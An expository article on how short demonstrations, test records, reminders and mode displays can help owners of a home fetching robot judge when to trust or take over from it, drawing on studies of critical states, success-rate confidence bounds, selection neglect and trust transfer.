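Huang and colleagues find critical states using two quantities from reinforcement learning, a way of training software by rewarding good results. A policy π gives the probability that the robot will choose each action in a given state. An action value *Q*(*s*, *a*) is an estimate of how good the outcome will be if the robot takes action *a* in state *s* and then acts as well as it can.

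One test uses the policy's entropy, which measures how evenly the probabilities are spread. It is low when the robot nearly always chooses the same action. A state *s* is critical if

−Σ π(*a*|*s*) log π(*a*|*s*) < *t*

where *t* is a threshold that the researchers choose. The other test uses action values, with a threshold of its own. A state is critical if

(highest *Q*(*s*, *a*)) − (average *Q*(*s*, *a*)) > *t*

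This gap is what the robot would lose, on average, by acting at random instead of taking the best action.

The table applies both tests to the fetching robot, using invented numbers. The robot can take three actions in each situation, and each action's value is its chance of success.

| Situation and actions | Action values | Gap | Policy | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing an empty floor: straight on, left, right | 0.95, 0.94, 0.93 | 0.01 | 40%, 30%, 30% | 1.57 |
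| Holding tea over the counter's edge: move it further in, let go, pull back | 0.95, 0.10, 0.45 | 0.45 | 96%, 2%, 2% | 0.28 |
| Passing a table: on the left, on the right, wait first | 0.95, 0.94, 0.93 | 0.01 | 96%, 2%, 2% | 0.28 |
| Gripping a wine glass: bowl, stem, rim | 0.90, 0.60, 0.20 | 0.33 | 40%, 30%, 30% | 1.57 |

With thresholds of 0.5 bits and 0.2, both tests select the tea and reject the empty floor, but they give different results for the other two situations. The entropy test selects the table, where the robot has a habit that makes no difference, and misses the wine glass, where the choice matters but the robot chooses inconsistently.

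Huang and colleagues made such disagreements less likely by rewarding their policies for randomness as well as for good results. A policy trained this way should be predictable only where that improves its results. Ordinary training can produce a policy that always picks one action, which would make every state look critical. Even with the reward for randomness, they found the value test more reliable, because a policy can earn that reward without behaving randomly. For example, it might output many different steering angles that all exceed the car's limit and so have the same effect.

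Both tests rely on the robot's learned value estimates, which may be wrong. If its software assigned letting go of the tea a value of 0.94 instead of 0.10, the gap would shrink to 0.17. The demonstration would then leave out this situation, even though letting go would still drop the tea on the floor.

Another method from 2018, HIGHLIGHTS, compares the best action with the worst. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that HIGHLIGHTS video clips helped people rank three Pac-Man players of different skill. When a robot has many possible actions, this measure can differ greatly from the value test, which uses the average. If 199 of 200 movements past a hot pan are safe and one knocks it over, the worst action is far below the best but hardly changes the average. HIGHLIGHTS would select that moment, and the value test would probably miss it.

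### Avoiding ten versions of the same moment

The most critical states are often nearly identical to one another. A robot lowering a cup near the counter's edge passes through many such states within a second, and these could fill the whole demonstration.

To avoid this, Huang and colleagues ran each of their driving policies for 10,000 time steps and kept the most critical 10% of states. They grouped these 1,000 states by similarity into ten clusters and showed the most critical state from each. They measured similarity using the output of the neural network's last hidden layer, which is its internal description of the scene just before it chooses an action. Two scenes that look different to a person can therefore be in the same cluster if the network represents them similarly.

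Clustering gives a varied set of situations but doesn't show how often each one arises. A situation that arises every day and one that arises once a year could each get one place out of ten.

### What people noticed in Pong

Huang and colleagues first tested how people respond to different faults in a set of critical states. They used Pong, a video game in which players hit a ball back and forth with paddles, and recruited 72 people online. A state in Pong is critical when the ball has almost reached the player's paddle.

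The researchers assembled the sets by hand so that each had at most one fault. One group saw only correct behaviour. Other groups saw a set with a wrong action, a set with a critical state missing, or one of two sets that included a state where little was at stake. A sixth group saw no states and learned only that the policy won 95% of the time. Everyone then looked at six game situations, two of them truly critical, and said whether they would take control.

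People reacted most strongly to the policy with the wrong action. They trusted it less than the correct one, were less willing to use it and thought it needed more help. A missing or unnecessary critical state did not significantly change these ratings. People who saw either fault tended to take control more often in the two critical situations, but the evidence was weak (*p* = 0.11). With only about 12 people per group, the study could have missed a moderate effect. Still, viewers can see a wrong action on the screen, but they notice a missing state only if they think of it themselves.

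Almost half of the participants who had seen only correct behaviour chose to take control in a critical situation, although they had watched the policy handle similar ones. Taking control required no effort in a questionnaire. The owner of a fetching robot would have to get up and carry the cup, so they might interrupt less often.

### Telling a better driver from a worse one

The main study used critical states from two trained policies, which steered a simulated car past slower traffic. Policy A had 10,000 rounds of training and policy B had 3,000. A crashed once every 700 time steps and B once every 640. Many crashes were unavoidable because the car could steer but not brake. However, B also failed in a few simple situations that A handled.

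Sixty people judged both policies. One group saw ten critical states from each policy, another watched a one-minute run of each, and the third saw each policy act in random states. All participants then rated how likely they would be to take control in nine situations, seven of them critical.

Only the critical-state group was significantly more likely to take control from the worse policy (*p* = 0.001). Their trust ratings also favoured the better policy, but what participants had seen did not significantly affect the difference in trust between the policies (*p* = 0.1). The critical states themselves may have revealed to participants that B was the worse policy. In at least two of them, the car did not need to do anything in particular, and participants agreed with A's critical states significantly more than with B's.

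This is some of the most direct evidence that a short demonstration can improve resolution, since people relied differently on policies of different quality. But participants only reported what they would do and never took over a car. The statistical test also treated each person's 14 answers about critical situations as largely separate evidence, which can make a result look more certain than it is. And because the study tested only one pair of policies, it can't show whether people could tell other policies apart.

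The critical-state group was also less likely than the others to take control in critical situations, whichever policy was driving. Huang and colleagues count this as a gain in trust. Intervening less was an improvement where the policy could handle the situation, but policy B would have failed in at least two of the seven situations. The reported tests combine all seven, so they don't show whether people intervened in the right ones.

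### A viewer who knows the task

Huang and colleagues assume that users are experts at the task and can compare the robot's critical states with their own. An expert who sees a wrong action, or notices that an important state is missing, can refuse to use the robot. Otherwise, the expert supervises it and takes control in any situation they consider critical but the robot apparently doesn't treat as critical.

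A demonstration of ten states makes that last judgement difficult. If the owner of the fetching robot never sees it react to a crawling child, that may be because its software doesn't treat the child as important, or because that situation ranked outside the top ten. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that users have to infer from the few states they see which others the robot treats as critical. They suggest modelling how people make this inference, then showing extra states to correct their mistakes.

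Most owners are experts at putting down a cup the way a person does. They may not think to check whether the robot can see a clean glass, because they can easily see one themselves. In care work, they may not know the task at all. Someone who has never helped a frail person out of a chair wouldn't know which moments are dangerous.

A policy might also perform well but have strange critical states. Huang and colleagues suspect that such a policy would fail in unfamiliar conditions, but they leave the question open.

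### Other ways of summarising a policy

People may not be able to tell a good robot from a bad one by watching them in critical states if both act correctly there. *I Don't Think So* (2021) raises this problem with HIGHLIGHTS and proposes showing the states in which two policies disagree.

In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) tested a similar idea with 280 people. Participants corrected a simulated player that collected coloured balls on a grid. After each round, the player received a new policy that could be better or worse than the old one. Most participants watched both policies and chose which to keep. Some of them saw the policies on the layout where they had just corrected the player, and others on the layout where the policies' scores differed most.

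When the new policy was worse overall, people who saw the layout with the biggest difference chose correctly 72.7% of the time, compared with 42.0% for those who saw the familiar layout, which is worse than chance. The familiar layout did help people judge improvements on that same layout, and they were about as satisfied with it as with the other. A robot that demonstrated a correction only on the cup it had just been corrected on could mislead its owner in the same way. However, the researchers could find the most revealing layout because the game gave every policy a score, and there is no such score for a robot's work in a kitchen.

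Summaries can also be written. *SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) tested summaries of simulated players that a large language model wrote from logs of their games, comparing them with HIGHLIGHTS videos. Of 192 participants, 75.5% preferred the text, but neither format was significantly better at helping people pick out the player it described. For one of the three players, people who read the text were more confident than those who watched the video, but not significantly more accurate. One summary described a habit that none of the experts who checked it had observed. A home robot could pair each written statement with a clip so that owners could check it.

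Mathematics teachers often ask students to correct mistakes. In *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, Narayan (2025) tested this method with 39 people learning how two simulated robots choose their routes. Some participants had to explain and correct wrong routes based on common errors by earlier learners. They did not predict the robots' routes significantly better than the other groups, either immediately or in a second test 24 to 36 hours later. Narayan reports that the method improves retention, but the changes between the two tests did not differ significantly between groups, and only 30 people took the second test.

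Demonstrations can also be tailored to the viewer. A method in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) estimates what a user believes about a robot's goals and chooses demonstrations to correct those beliefs, much as Gao and colleagues did for beliefs about reach.

### Robots run by vision-language-action models

Many newer robots use vision-language-action models, large neural networks that turn camera images and an instruction into movements. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes one such robot that folded laundry in an unfamiliar home for more than two hours without interruption. Neither of Huang and colleagues' tests applies directly to it.

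The value test needs a value for each possible action. Amin and colleagues trained a separate network to estimate how many steps remain until the robot succeeds. Its rating falls when the robot makes a mistake, but it rates the situation rather than each available action. Huang and colleagues note that one can get action values from such ratings by trying each action for one step and rating the result. A real robot can't undo letting go of a cup to try another action, so this would require a simulator.

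The entropy test needs the probabilities of the model's movements, but the model creates them by flow matching, which gradually turns random noise into a movement. Amin and colleagues explain that such models don't readily provide these probabilities. As a possible substitute, *Evaluating Uncertainty and Quality of Vision-Language-Action-enabled Robots* (2025) describes giving the model the same input repeatedly and measuring how much its movements vary.

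*DIVER* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that models proposed similar movements when a robot was moving through free space, and more varied ones just before it gripped something or put it down. This is the opposite of the pattern expected under the entropy test, where low variation would mark a critical state. At 500 moments in a simulated kitchen, the researchers ran the simulation forward from each proposed movement to estimate its chance of success. The gap in estimated success between the best proposal and the average one tended to be larger when the proposals varied more (rank correlation 0.493).

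Differences in training may explain part of the reversal. Huang and colleagues rewarded randomness where it did no harm, whereas vision-language-action models learn largely by imitating human demonstrations. The gap also means something different in each paper, because Huang and colleagues average over all possible actions and Park and colleagues average only over those the model proposes. In the earlier table, weighting each action by how often the robot chooses it reduces the gap for the tea from 0.45 to 0.03, because the robot almost always moves the cup further in. The wine glass gap stays large, at 0.30.

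Variation can therefore help find moments when the robot may choose badly, but not those when it reliably makes an important choice. An owner needs to see both to know when to step in, as with the wine glass, and when not to, as with the tea.

A correlation of 0.493 also leaves room for many mistakes. *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating for Cost-Aware Language-Model Guidance in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that uncertainty is an imperfect guide because an unfamiliar situation can have an obvious best action, while a familiar one can require a delicate choice. *PAPO-VLA* (2026) checks more directly by estimating whether a successful attempt would have gone worse with a different action at a given moment.

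These methods were designed to improve robots, and Park and colleagues' method raised a real arm's average success rate on four tasks from 58.3% to 71.9%. Park and colleagues did not show the selected moments to users, so the benefit that Huang and colleagues found for viewers remains untested with these models.

### Choosing likely failures

A maker that can't obtain action values can still record where its robot fails. Failures may be concentrated in a few situations. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026), a robot failed 11 of 19 attempts at a stove task and 14 of 22 at a cup task. All 11 stove failures happened on the lid, and all 14 cup failures came from one arrangement of the objects, so two clips, one of each situation, could have warned an owner about all 25 failures.

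*RoboMD* (Sagar, Duan et al., 2024) searches for situations where a robot is likely to fail, using only a record of successes and failures. The software learns to place conditions with similar outcomes close together, then searches for the regions where failure is likely. In simulation, it predicted the effects of 21 changes that were not in its training data, with 61% to 80% accuracy depending on the task. One was a black table, which few owners would recognise as a hazard. The researchers also applied the method to three vision-language-action models, but only with changes from its training data.

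Once the maker knows a likely failure, it needs a way to show that failure without breaking anything. *StressDream* (2026) takes a model that generates video of the results of a robot's actions and steers it toward serious outcomes that ordinary generation misses. The method avoids outcomes that the model rates as implausible, such as sweets spilling from a closed bag. A maker could use such a video to show a glass breaking, but should label it as generated because it is a prediction, not a record of what the robot did.

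In *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates*, Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 112 people online different combinations of success rates and written descriptions of failures, taken from real tests of general-purpose robots. After excluding 11 participants, they found that 63% considered a description of the robot's most likely failure useful, but these descriptions did not significantly improve predictions of whether the robot would succeed. Only an estimated success rate for the task improved predictions significantly, and even then people were right just 61.9% of the time.

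That comparison somewhat understates the value of the descriptions, because knowing how a robot fails is more useful for supervising it than for predicting a single result. An owner who knows that the robot tends to pick up the wrong bottle can check the label before it pours.

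## How much a short demonstration can tell a user

Participants in a study by Sheidlower and colleagues predicted a robot's results better when they had its estimated success rate for the task. A demonstration usually shows a few attempts, and the owner has to estimate the success rate from them.

One attempt is enough to show a user a fixed limit, such as how far the robot can reach, at least until a part wears out. But the robot may carry one wine glass safely and drop the next, so a user would need to see more than one attempt to judge how often it succeeds.

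### Four glasses in a row

Suppose the robot carries four wine glasses without breaking any. If its true success rate is *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of this is *p*<sup>4</sup>. A robot that succeeds 95% of the time would do it in 81% of sessions, and one that succeeds 60% of the time would do it in 13%. Four unbroken glasses are therefore some evidence that the robot is the better one, but they don't rule out the worse one.

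To find the lowest rate that the evidence leaves open, one can exclude every rate that would give a perfect run less than a 5% chance. For *n* successes in *n* attempts, the lowest remaining rate satisfies *p*<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, which means that

*p* = 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>

For four glasses, this is 0.47. Statisticians call it a one-sided 95% lower confidence bound, because bounds calculated this way for many robots would be too high at most 5% of the time. The robot's actual rate may well be much higher.

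| Successes without a failure | Lowest true success rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 4 | 47% |
| 14 | 81% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |

An owner who will delegate only if the assistant succeeds more than 80% of the time would need to see it deliver 14 glasses without breaking any. If the owner's threshold were 95%, they would need to see 59 safe deliveries. If one glass broke, the number of attempts needed for the 95% threshold would rise from 59 to 93. At a minute per fetch, 59 attempts take about an hour, and they test only one kind of object in one operating mode.

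*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, states the same formula as an upper limit on the failure rate, which is 13.9% after 20 perfect attempts and 5.8% after 50. A common shortcut, 3/*n*, works well for 50 attempts but badly for four, where it gives a limit of 75% instead of 53%.

### Test records alongside examples

The maker can run hundreds of attempts before selling the robot, so a demonstration mode should report those results as well as show examples. The examples can show details that numbers can't capture, such as what a secure grip looks like and what the robot does when a glass starts to slip.

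Even robotics researchers often run too few tests. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot hands, calculates that estimating one success rate to within ten percentage points takes about 100 real attempts, but finds that papers in the field most often use ten. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) used 50 attempts per task, policy and condition, and warns that its real-world results may still miss small effects. In an example from *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024), one policy succeeded at a pancake task in 15 of 18 attempts (83%) and another in 11 of 17 (65%). Even with that gap, there is an 11% chance that the second policy is the better one.

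A percentage alone doesn't show how few attempts it is based on. One of Sheidlower and colleagues' sample messages to users reported that a robot had succeeded at a similar task "4/5 times, or 80% of the time". By the same kind of calculation, four successes in five are compatible with a true rate as low as 34%. Even when participants reported the highest confidence that a robot would succeed, its estimated success rate averaged about 76%, which Sheidlower and colleagues consider a possible sign of miscalibration. The fetching robot's owner may therefore find "about one glass in four will break" more useful than "76%".

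The record also has to specify what counts as a success. *Physical AI* recommends separating tasks that a robot completed unaided from those that needed a retry or human help.

### How selection breaks the inference

The formula assumes that the owner sees every attempt. If a presenter keeps trying until four glasses in a row arrive safely and then shows only those, any robot that ever succeeds will eventually pass, so the four glasses support no lower bound. Promotional videos have this problem, and live sessions can too. *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (2024) proposes confidence bounds for robot policies, but *Physical AI* points out that these don't allow a tester to stop whenever the results look good. The tester has to set the number of attempts beforehand.

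A robot may also do well only in the place where its makers prepared it. Wang, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *IndustrialVLA-Bench*, tested released robot policies in simulation. The three whose tests followed the official protocol succeeded in 96.5% to 97.9% of attempts at standard tasks. Their success rates fell to between 45% and 71% when the camera's viewpoint changed, but changes in lighting lowered them by about three percentage points at most. Moving a robot from a showroom to a kitchen changes both the viewpoint and the lighting, and its owner would probably worry more about the lighting.

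Repeating an attempt in the same setting adds little evidence about a robot's reliability. If a robot picks up one glass 59 times from the same spot on the same afternoon, the attempts aren't independent, because whatever made the first one easy also helped with the rest. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) therefore recommends reporting how far trials from the same session depend on one another, along with the number of trials and the uncertainty.

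A demonstrator can also choose easy objects. In tests that *Physical AI* describes, two-fingered grippers succeeded in 12% of attempts to grasp transparent objects, because depth cameras misread such objects. Correcting the depth readings with software raised the rate to 72%. A demonstration with only china cups would not reveal the problem. For claims about unfamiliar objects, *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* counts objects instead of attempts, and calculates that a margin of error of ten percentage points requires 93 objects.

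People often fail to allow for selection, at least with investments. Koehler and Mercer (2009) found in *Selection Neglect in Mutual Fund Advertisements* that both novice investors and financial professionals treated advertised results as typical unless the advertisement made the selection obvious. They also found that the funds companies chose to advertise had a median performance rank between the 79th and 100th percentiles.

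A simple cue about the full set of funds could correct the mistake. But *Everyday Econometricians* (Barron, Huck and Jehiel, 2024) reports strong selection neglect in an investment game, even though participants were fully informed about how the data arose. Telling viewers that clips are "selected highlights" may therefore not be enough. A label such as "These four clips come from 20 attempts, 12 of which succeeded" at least gives them the number they need.

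### When the demonstration is all failures

A maker could overcorrect by showing mostly critical states and likely failures, but that selection could also mislead, by teaching users to trust the assistant too little. Suppose an owner starts with a trust of 0.80, as in the earlier example of Guo and Yang's counting model (*a* = 8, *b* = 2). The owner then watches three staged accidents and counts them like ordinary failures, each with a weight of 3. Their trust falls to 8/19, or 0.42, and it would take 36 successes to return to 0.80.

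A staged accident gives the owner no reason to lower their estimate of the success rate, because the maker could have shown the same one whether it happens once in ten fetches or once in a thousand. To prevent this misunderstanding, the session can give the usual frequency of each case as it is shown, as in this invented example for autonomous mode.

| What the owner sees | Test record given with it |
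|---|---|
| A cup arrives safely | 190 of 200 cups arrived intact |
| A cup slips as the robot lets go | This caused 4 of the 10 failures |
| A wine glass arrives safely | 60 of 100 wine glasses arrived intact |
| A wine glass falls because the robot misjudged its edge | This caused 30 of the 40 failures |

According to the records, the robot is better with one kind of object than the other. The owner sees one success and one failure with each kind, so the examples alone would suggest that it is equally good with both.

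Still, people who know that examples were selected but fail to account for it could also remember the crash and forget the robot's record. A demonstration mode could check by asking the owner how many of the next ten wine glasses they expect to arrive safely. If the owner says two, the session has made them too pessimistic, and the demonstration mode can repeat the record before they start using the robot.

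### How trust spreads to other tasks

No demonstration can cover everything a household will ask for, so owners have to generalise. *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction* (Soh, Xie and colleagues, 2018) studied how people do this, using 32 participants and a Fetch robot in a laboratory furnished like a studio apartment. The robot either picked up and placed everyday objects or moved around the room. Each participant first sorted 12 of these tasks by type and difficulty, then watched two live demonstrations of tasks from one group, either both successful or both unsuccessful. Before and after the demonstrations, participants rated their trust in the robot for three other tasks on a seven-point scale.

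Trust carried over mainly to similar tasks. After the demonstrations, participants' trust in the robot for another task of the same type differed by only 0.28 points from their trust in it for the task they had seen, compared with 1.78 points for a task of the other type. Both successes and failures still somewhat changed trust in the robot for the other type of task. A session in which the robot repeatedly drops objects could therefore make an owner doubt its ability to cross a room.

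The difficulty of the task also affected how far trust carried over. People who saw the robot succeed at a hard task trusted it almost as much with an easier one, with a difference of 0.5 points. Success at an easy task carried over much less to a harder one, with a difference of 2.0 points. (The paper's text swaps these two averages, but its figure and stated conclusion support this reading.) The effect of failure seemed to carry over in the other direction, from easy tasks to hard ones, though that result was not statistically significant. *When To Seek Help* (2024) also found that success at complex tasks raised trust more than success at simple ones.

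These are sensible ways to generalise, but they depend on people's ideas of what is similar and difficult. The robot's demonstrations were pre-programmed, so Soh and colleagues could not compare trust with a real success rate. Research on other AI systems gives reason to doubt that such generalisations are accurate. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expected an AI agent's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence that they weren't. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024), people used one answer to predict whether the next would be right. Their confidence tracked actual performance less clearly when the answers came from language models than when they came from humans.

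Soh and colleagues also built models that predict how much a person will trust a robot to do a task, based on the task's description. For new participants, their best model's average error was 0.158 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.182 for a model that used a single level of trust for all tasks. A maker could use such predictions to find untested requests for which owners are likely to trust the robot too much after a demonstration. The models capture little about physics, though. One predicted that a person who had seen the robot avoid obstacles would rate their trust in it to navigate to the moon at 0.83.

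### What the robot can do and what it is trying to do

An owner may be sure the robot can carry tea past a child and still worry that it will choose the quickest route. Xie, Bodala and colleagues (2019), in *Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks*, call the first belief inferred capability and the second inferred intention, which covers a robot's goals and the risks it accepts. They tested both in an online game that 400 people played with a simulated drone. Half believed another person was choosing where the drone went, although the same software controlled it for everyone.

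The drone came in four versions, combining high or low capability with a cautious or risk-taking policy. The capable versions succeeded on 100% of search missions in clear weather, 83% in rain and 66% in thunderstorms. The less capable ones succeeded on 66% in clear weather and none in rain or thunderstorms. Participants saw the results of five search missions, then faced three mapping and three fire-fighting missions without seeing the results. On each of these six missions, they could either let the drone choose between two locations or give up points to steer it themselves.

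Mapping and searching both needed skill at taking photographs in various kinds of weather, but mapping involved a choice between accuracy and coverage. Fire-fighting needed a new skill but involved the same choice between risk and reward as searching. Among the 200 people who knew they were working with a robot, ratings changed between tasks by these average amounts, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Belief about the drone | Searching to mapping | Searching to fire-fighting |
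|---|---|---|
| Capability | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Intention | 0.22 | 0.16 |

A smaller change means that more of the belief carried over. Beliefs about capability carried over better to the task that used the same skill, and beliefs about intention carried over better to the task with the same kind of risk. (One sentence in the paper reverses the intention result.) The differences are statistically significant but small, so people only partly separated the two beliefs.

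Both beliefs influenced delegation. People who preferred the riskier location were more likely to delegate if they thought the drone took risks, and people who preferred the safer one were less likely to. Leaving intention out of the statistical model of delegation worsened its fit about twice as much as leaving out capability. A model based only on overall trust fit almost as badly as the one without intention. People also reported more trust in the supposed human player than in the robot, but did not delegate to that player significantly more often.

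A cautious robot could seem more capable than it was. Of the people who had the less capable, cautious robot, 22.5% thought it was highly capable and cautious. Xie and colleagues suggest that it succeeded more often because it chose safer missions. A robot that fetches objects could likewise have an excellent record because it refuses difficult ones, so its owner also needs to know how often it refuses.

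The game made the drone's intentions unusually easy to read, because participants saw each location's risks and rewards before it chose. A user who sees a kitchen robot go the long way round the table may not be able to tell whether it is avoiding a child or has not noticed the shorter route.

### From a cup to glassware, medicine and a crowded room

When the fetching robot delivers a plastic cup, its owner learns that it can find, grip and carry at least one object of that size. That is a reason to expect success with a similar cup, but a weaker reason to expect it with a wine glass. Soh and colleagues' participants generally considered a glass cup harder than a plastic one, so many owners would probably be more careful with glass. But if they think only of breakage, they may send the robot for a clear plastic cup, which could be just as hard for it to see. Success with a wine glass is better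 evidence about an opaque cup than the reverse, so it may be better to use the glass in a short demonstration and show the user the robot's 60% success rate with it.

Delivering a cup doesn't show whether the robot can tell two pill bottles apart or read the dose on a label. It shows only that the robot can probably carry the medicine, since a closed bottle is light and doesn't spill. Supporting the 99% threshold worked out earlier for high-stakes jobs would take 299 correct deliveries in a row. Intention matters too, because a robot that is unsure which bottle its owner wants can ask or guess. The owner could place two similar bottles side by side to see which it does, though one attempt can't show that it always does the same.

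A crowded room mainly tests how the robot moves. Participants in Soh and colleagues' study largely treated this as separate from handling objects, and the owner should too. Watching the robot carry a cup across an empty floor doesn't show whether it will notice a person stepping into its path, or whether it will then wait or squeeze past. A demonstration could have someone stand in a doorway while the robot approaches with an empty cup. The owner would see how much room it leaves and how long it waits, and could decide whether they would do the same. To find out how often the robot fails to notice someone, the maker would have to test it with many people in many rooms.

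## Keeping users' beliefs accurate after the first session

Suppose the owner of the fetching robot finishes the first session correctly believing that it is good with cups, poor with wine glasses, and unable to detect a hot pan. Six months later, some of these beliefs may be wrong. The owner may have forgotten about hot pans because the robot has never gone near one, and months without a broken cup may have made them trust the robot more in general. A software update or a worn gripper may also have changed what the robot can do.

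### Forgetting limits that never come up

The clearest evidence of forgetting comes from an on-road study of adaptive cruise control, *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC* (Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues, 2015). Its 15 drivers tended to forget limits they had read about but never encountered. Their trust levelled off at a fairly high level and did not fall again, so an overall trust rating would not have revealed the forgetting.

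The drivers repeated one route, so some limits would probably never come up. Home robots also tend to repeat the same few chores. If the fetching robot encounters a hot pan on one fetch in 200, about 61% of owners will not see this happen in their first 100 fetches (0.995<sup>100</sup>). In Guo and Yang's counting model, 100 successes would raise an owner's trust from 0.80 to 0.98, although none of them is evidence about hot pans.

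Forgetting can happen quickly. In Beggiato's simulator study, which had three drives within six weeks, drivers were less careful by the second drive about problems they hadn't met. A yearly reminder would probably come too late. *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes* suggests showing reminders on the car's display, and says these could also point out available functions and their uses. On a home robot, similar reminders could correct undertrust by telling an owner who still carries soup by hand that the robot can do it.

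### Six months with a new car

In *An Examination of How Longer-Term Exposure and User Experiences Affect Drivers' Mental Models*, Carney, Gaspar and colleagues (2022) recruited 39 people who had just bought their first car with adaptive cruise control, and analysed data from 37 of them. The owners took the same test six times in about six months. It had eight questions about what the system does and 15 about its limitations, and owners rated their confidence in their true-or-false answers.

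| Measure | At the start | After 24 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers about functions | 89.5% | 87.8% |
| Correct answers about limitations | 57.5% | 65.9% |
| Confidence | 70.6% | 84.1% |

Only the rise in confidence was statistically significant, though the improvement on limitations came close (*p* = 0.07). The confidence figures are average ratings from 1 to 4, divided by 4, so someone with no confidence would score 25%. Comparing 84.1% with 65.9% therefore doesn't show how overconfident the owners were. The clear rise in confidence, alongside little or no improvement in knowledge, is more informative.

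Carney and colleagues also sorted the owners into four groups by their final knowledge and confidence. The 12 owners in the most worrying group had low scores but high confidence. Their knowledge had fallen by 3.6 points since the first test, and their confidence had risen by 18.5. Some of this pattern may come from the sorting, because owners who happened to do badly on the last test were more likely to end up in a low-scoring group, which would then appear to have declined. The sorting doesn't affect the rise in confidence across all 37 owners.

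Uneventful driving could explain that rise, but the study can't establish it. The researchers acknowledge that their data don't show why some owners learned and others didn't.

Twenty-seven of the owners later drove in a simulator, where they met the same hazards as the drivers in the AAA Foundation's earlier study. After six months of use, they knew more than that study's less-informed group but less than the group given detailed instruction. They were also slower than the instructed drivers to react to the slow motorcycle. Because the groups came from separate studies, other differences between the drivers may have contributed. The journal version, *Longer-term exposure vs training* (2022), recommends that training concentrate on limitations.

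Seeing rare problems may improve users' understanding more than extra hours of ordinary use. In the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Change in Mental Models of ADAS in Relation to Quantity and Quality* (2023), 16 newcomers to cruise control drove a simulator four times, about a week apart. All of them encountered routine difficulties, such as slow vehicles ahead, and one group also encountered rare ones, such as a vehicle straddling two lanes. After one session, that group understood the system as well as the other group did after four, and its understanding remained better throughout the study. With so few drivers, the size of the advantage is uncertain, but the result supports showing users a staged rare failure rather than waiting for one to occur.

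### Few robots have stayed in homes for long

Similar evidence from home robots is scarce. *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia* (2026) notes that researchers have put relatively few manipulation robots into homes for repeated use. In *Independence in the Home* (2023), one person with quadriplegia steered a Stretch robot with head movements for a week. *Multiple Ways of Working with Users to Develop Physically Assistive Robots* (2024) describes several week-long trials of Stretch in one user's home.

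These projects developed ways for people to control a robot themselves, so they offer little evidence about whether users forget what a robot's software can't do. Syrdal's participants visited a robot house for up to two months, but their questionnaires were about what role they wanted the robot to have. To study forgetting, researchers could ask owners every month how often they expect the robot to succeed with cups, glasses and soup in each mode, then compare the answers with the robot's log.

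### Noticing that the robot has changed

A long record of success can hide a recent decline. Suppose the owner has seen the fetching robot deliver 190 of 200 cups safely and gives every fetch equal weight. Its gripper then wears down, and its true success rate falls to 75%. That is below the 80% threshold, so the owner should start carrying the cups. But the owner's average would not fall to 80% until after another 600 fetches, 150 of them ending in a dropped cup. Real owners would become suspicious much sooner, but a lifetime total alone would not help them, so the app should show recent results separately.

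Improvements can also go unnoticed. If an update raises the success rate with wine glasses from 60% to 90%, an owner who has learned to carry glasses by hand will see no evidence of it, and the maker's test record will be out of date.

No experiment on software updates or worn parts in home robots appears to exist. The closest evidence comes from a simulated drone whose reliability suddenly fell. Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, had people fly it along a road and decide at each checkpoint whether to let it look for potholes or inspect the picture themselves. The drone was 90% reliable for the first six checkpoints. Then a thunderstorm reduced its reliability to 50%, while people who inspected the pictures were right about 86% of the time.

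An indicator on the screen always showed how reliable the drone was. One group had only this indicator, while for the other four the software also checked for overtrust. It warned people when they chose the drone even though their own inspection would have been better, if they had done the same at one or both of the previous two checkpoints. Each of these four groups got a different warning.

| Warning, in addition to the indicator | Inspected by hand in good weather | Inspected by hand in the storm |
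|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 22% |
| Cartoon drone with expressive eyes | 20% | 37% |
| Red warning sign | 11% | 37% |
| Falling tone | 20% | 42% |
| "This choice might not be a good idea" | 17% | 63% |

All the groups with warnings changed their behaviour significantly, but the group with only the indicator did not, even though it could also see and hear the storm. The written warning worked best, and people came to need it less. It appeared for 45% of that group at the tenth checkpoint and 7% at the fifteenth.

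Some of them may have obeyed the message without revising their opinion of the drone. The group's accuracy in the storm was 72%, compared with 60% for the group without warnings, but accuracy did not differ significantly across the five groups. The analysis also left out 78 of the 194 participants, who had flown off course and run out of time. Because everyone had the indicator, the experiment can't show whether the warnings would have worked without it.

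This software could use the experimenters' settings to determine when a person would do better than the drone. A home robot that fetches objects would have a harder job, because it would have to estimate both its own chance of success and its owner's.

### Showing mode, control and perception

*Can you do this?* (2020) distinguishes between robots' assessments of their own abilities made before, during and after a task. A first demonstration can show how well the robot usually does. During a fetch, the robot can report on the cup in its hand, and afterwards it can explain why it dropped the cup.

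The current mode is one of the simplest things to report. Mohammad, Kim and colleagues warn in *Do I have it?* that small misunderstandings about what a car's automation can do may be fatal. Pagliarani and colleagues point out that unclear modes can lead people to put a hand in the wrong place or step into a robot's workspace at the wrong time. They add that a robot that hesitates may be acting cautiously, giving way, making a new plan or failing. If the fetching robot halts with a cup of tea, its owner can learn from the display whether to act ("Safe stop: take the cup") or wait ("Finding another route"). The display should also show when an operator takes over or hands back control, because the robot's success with glassware can change then.

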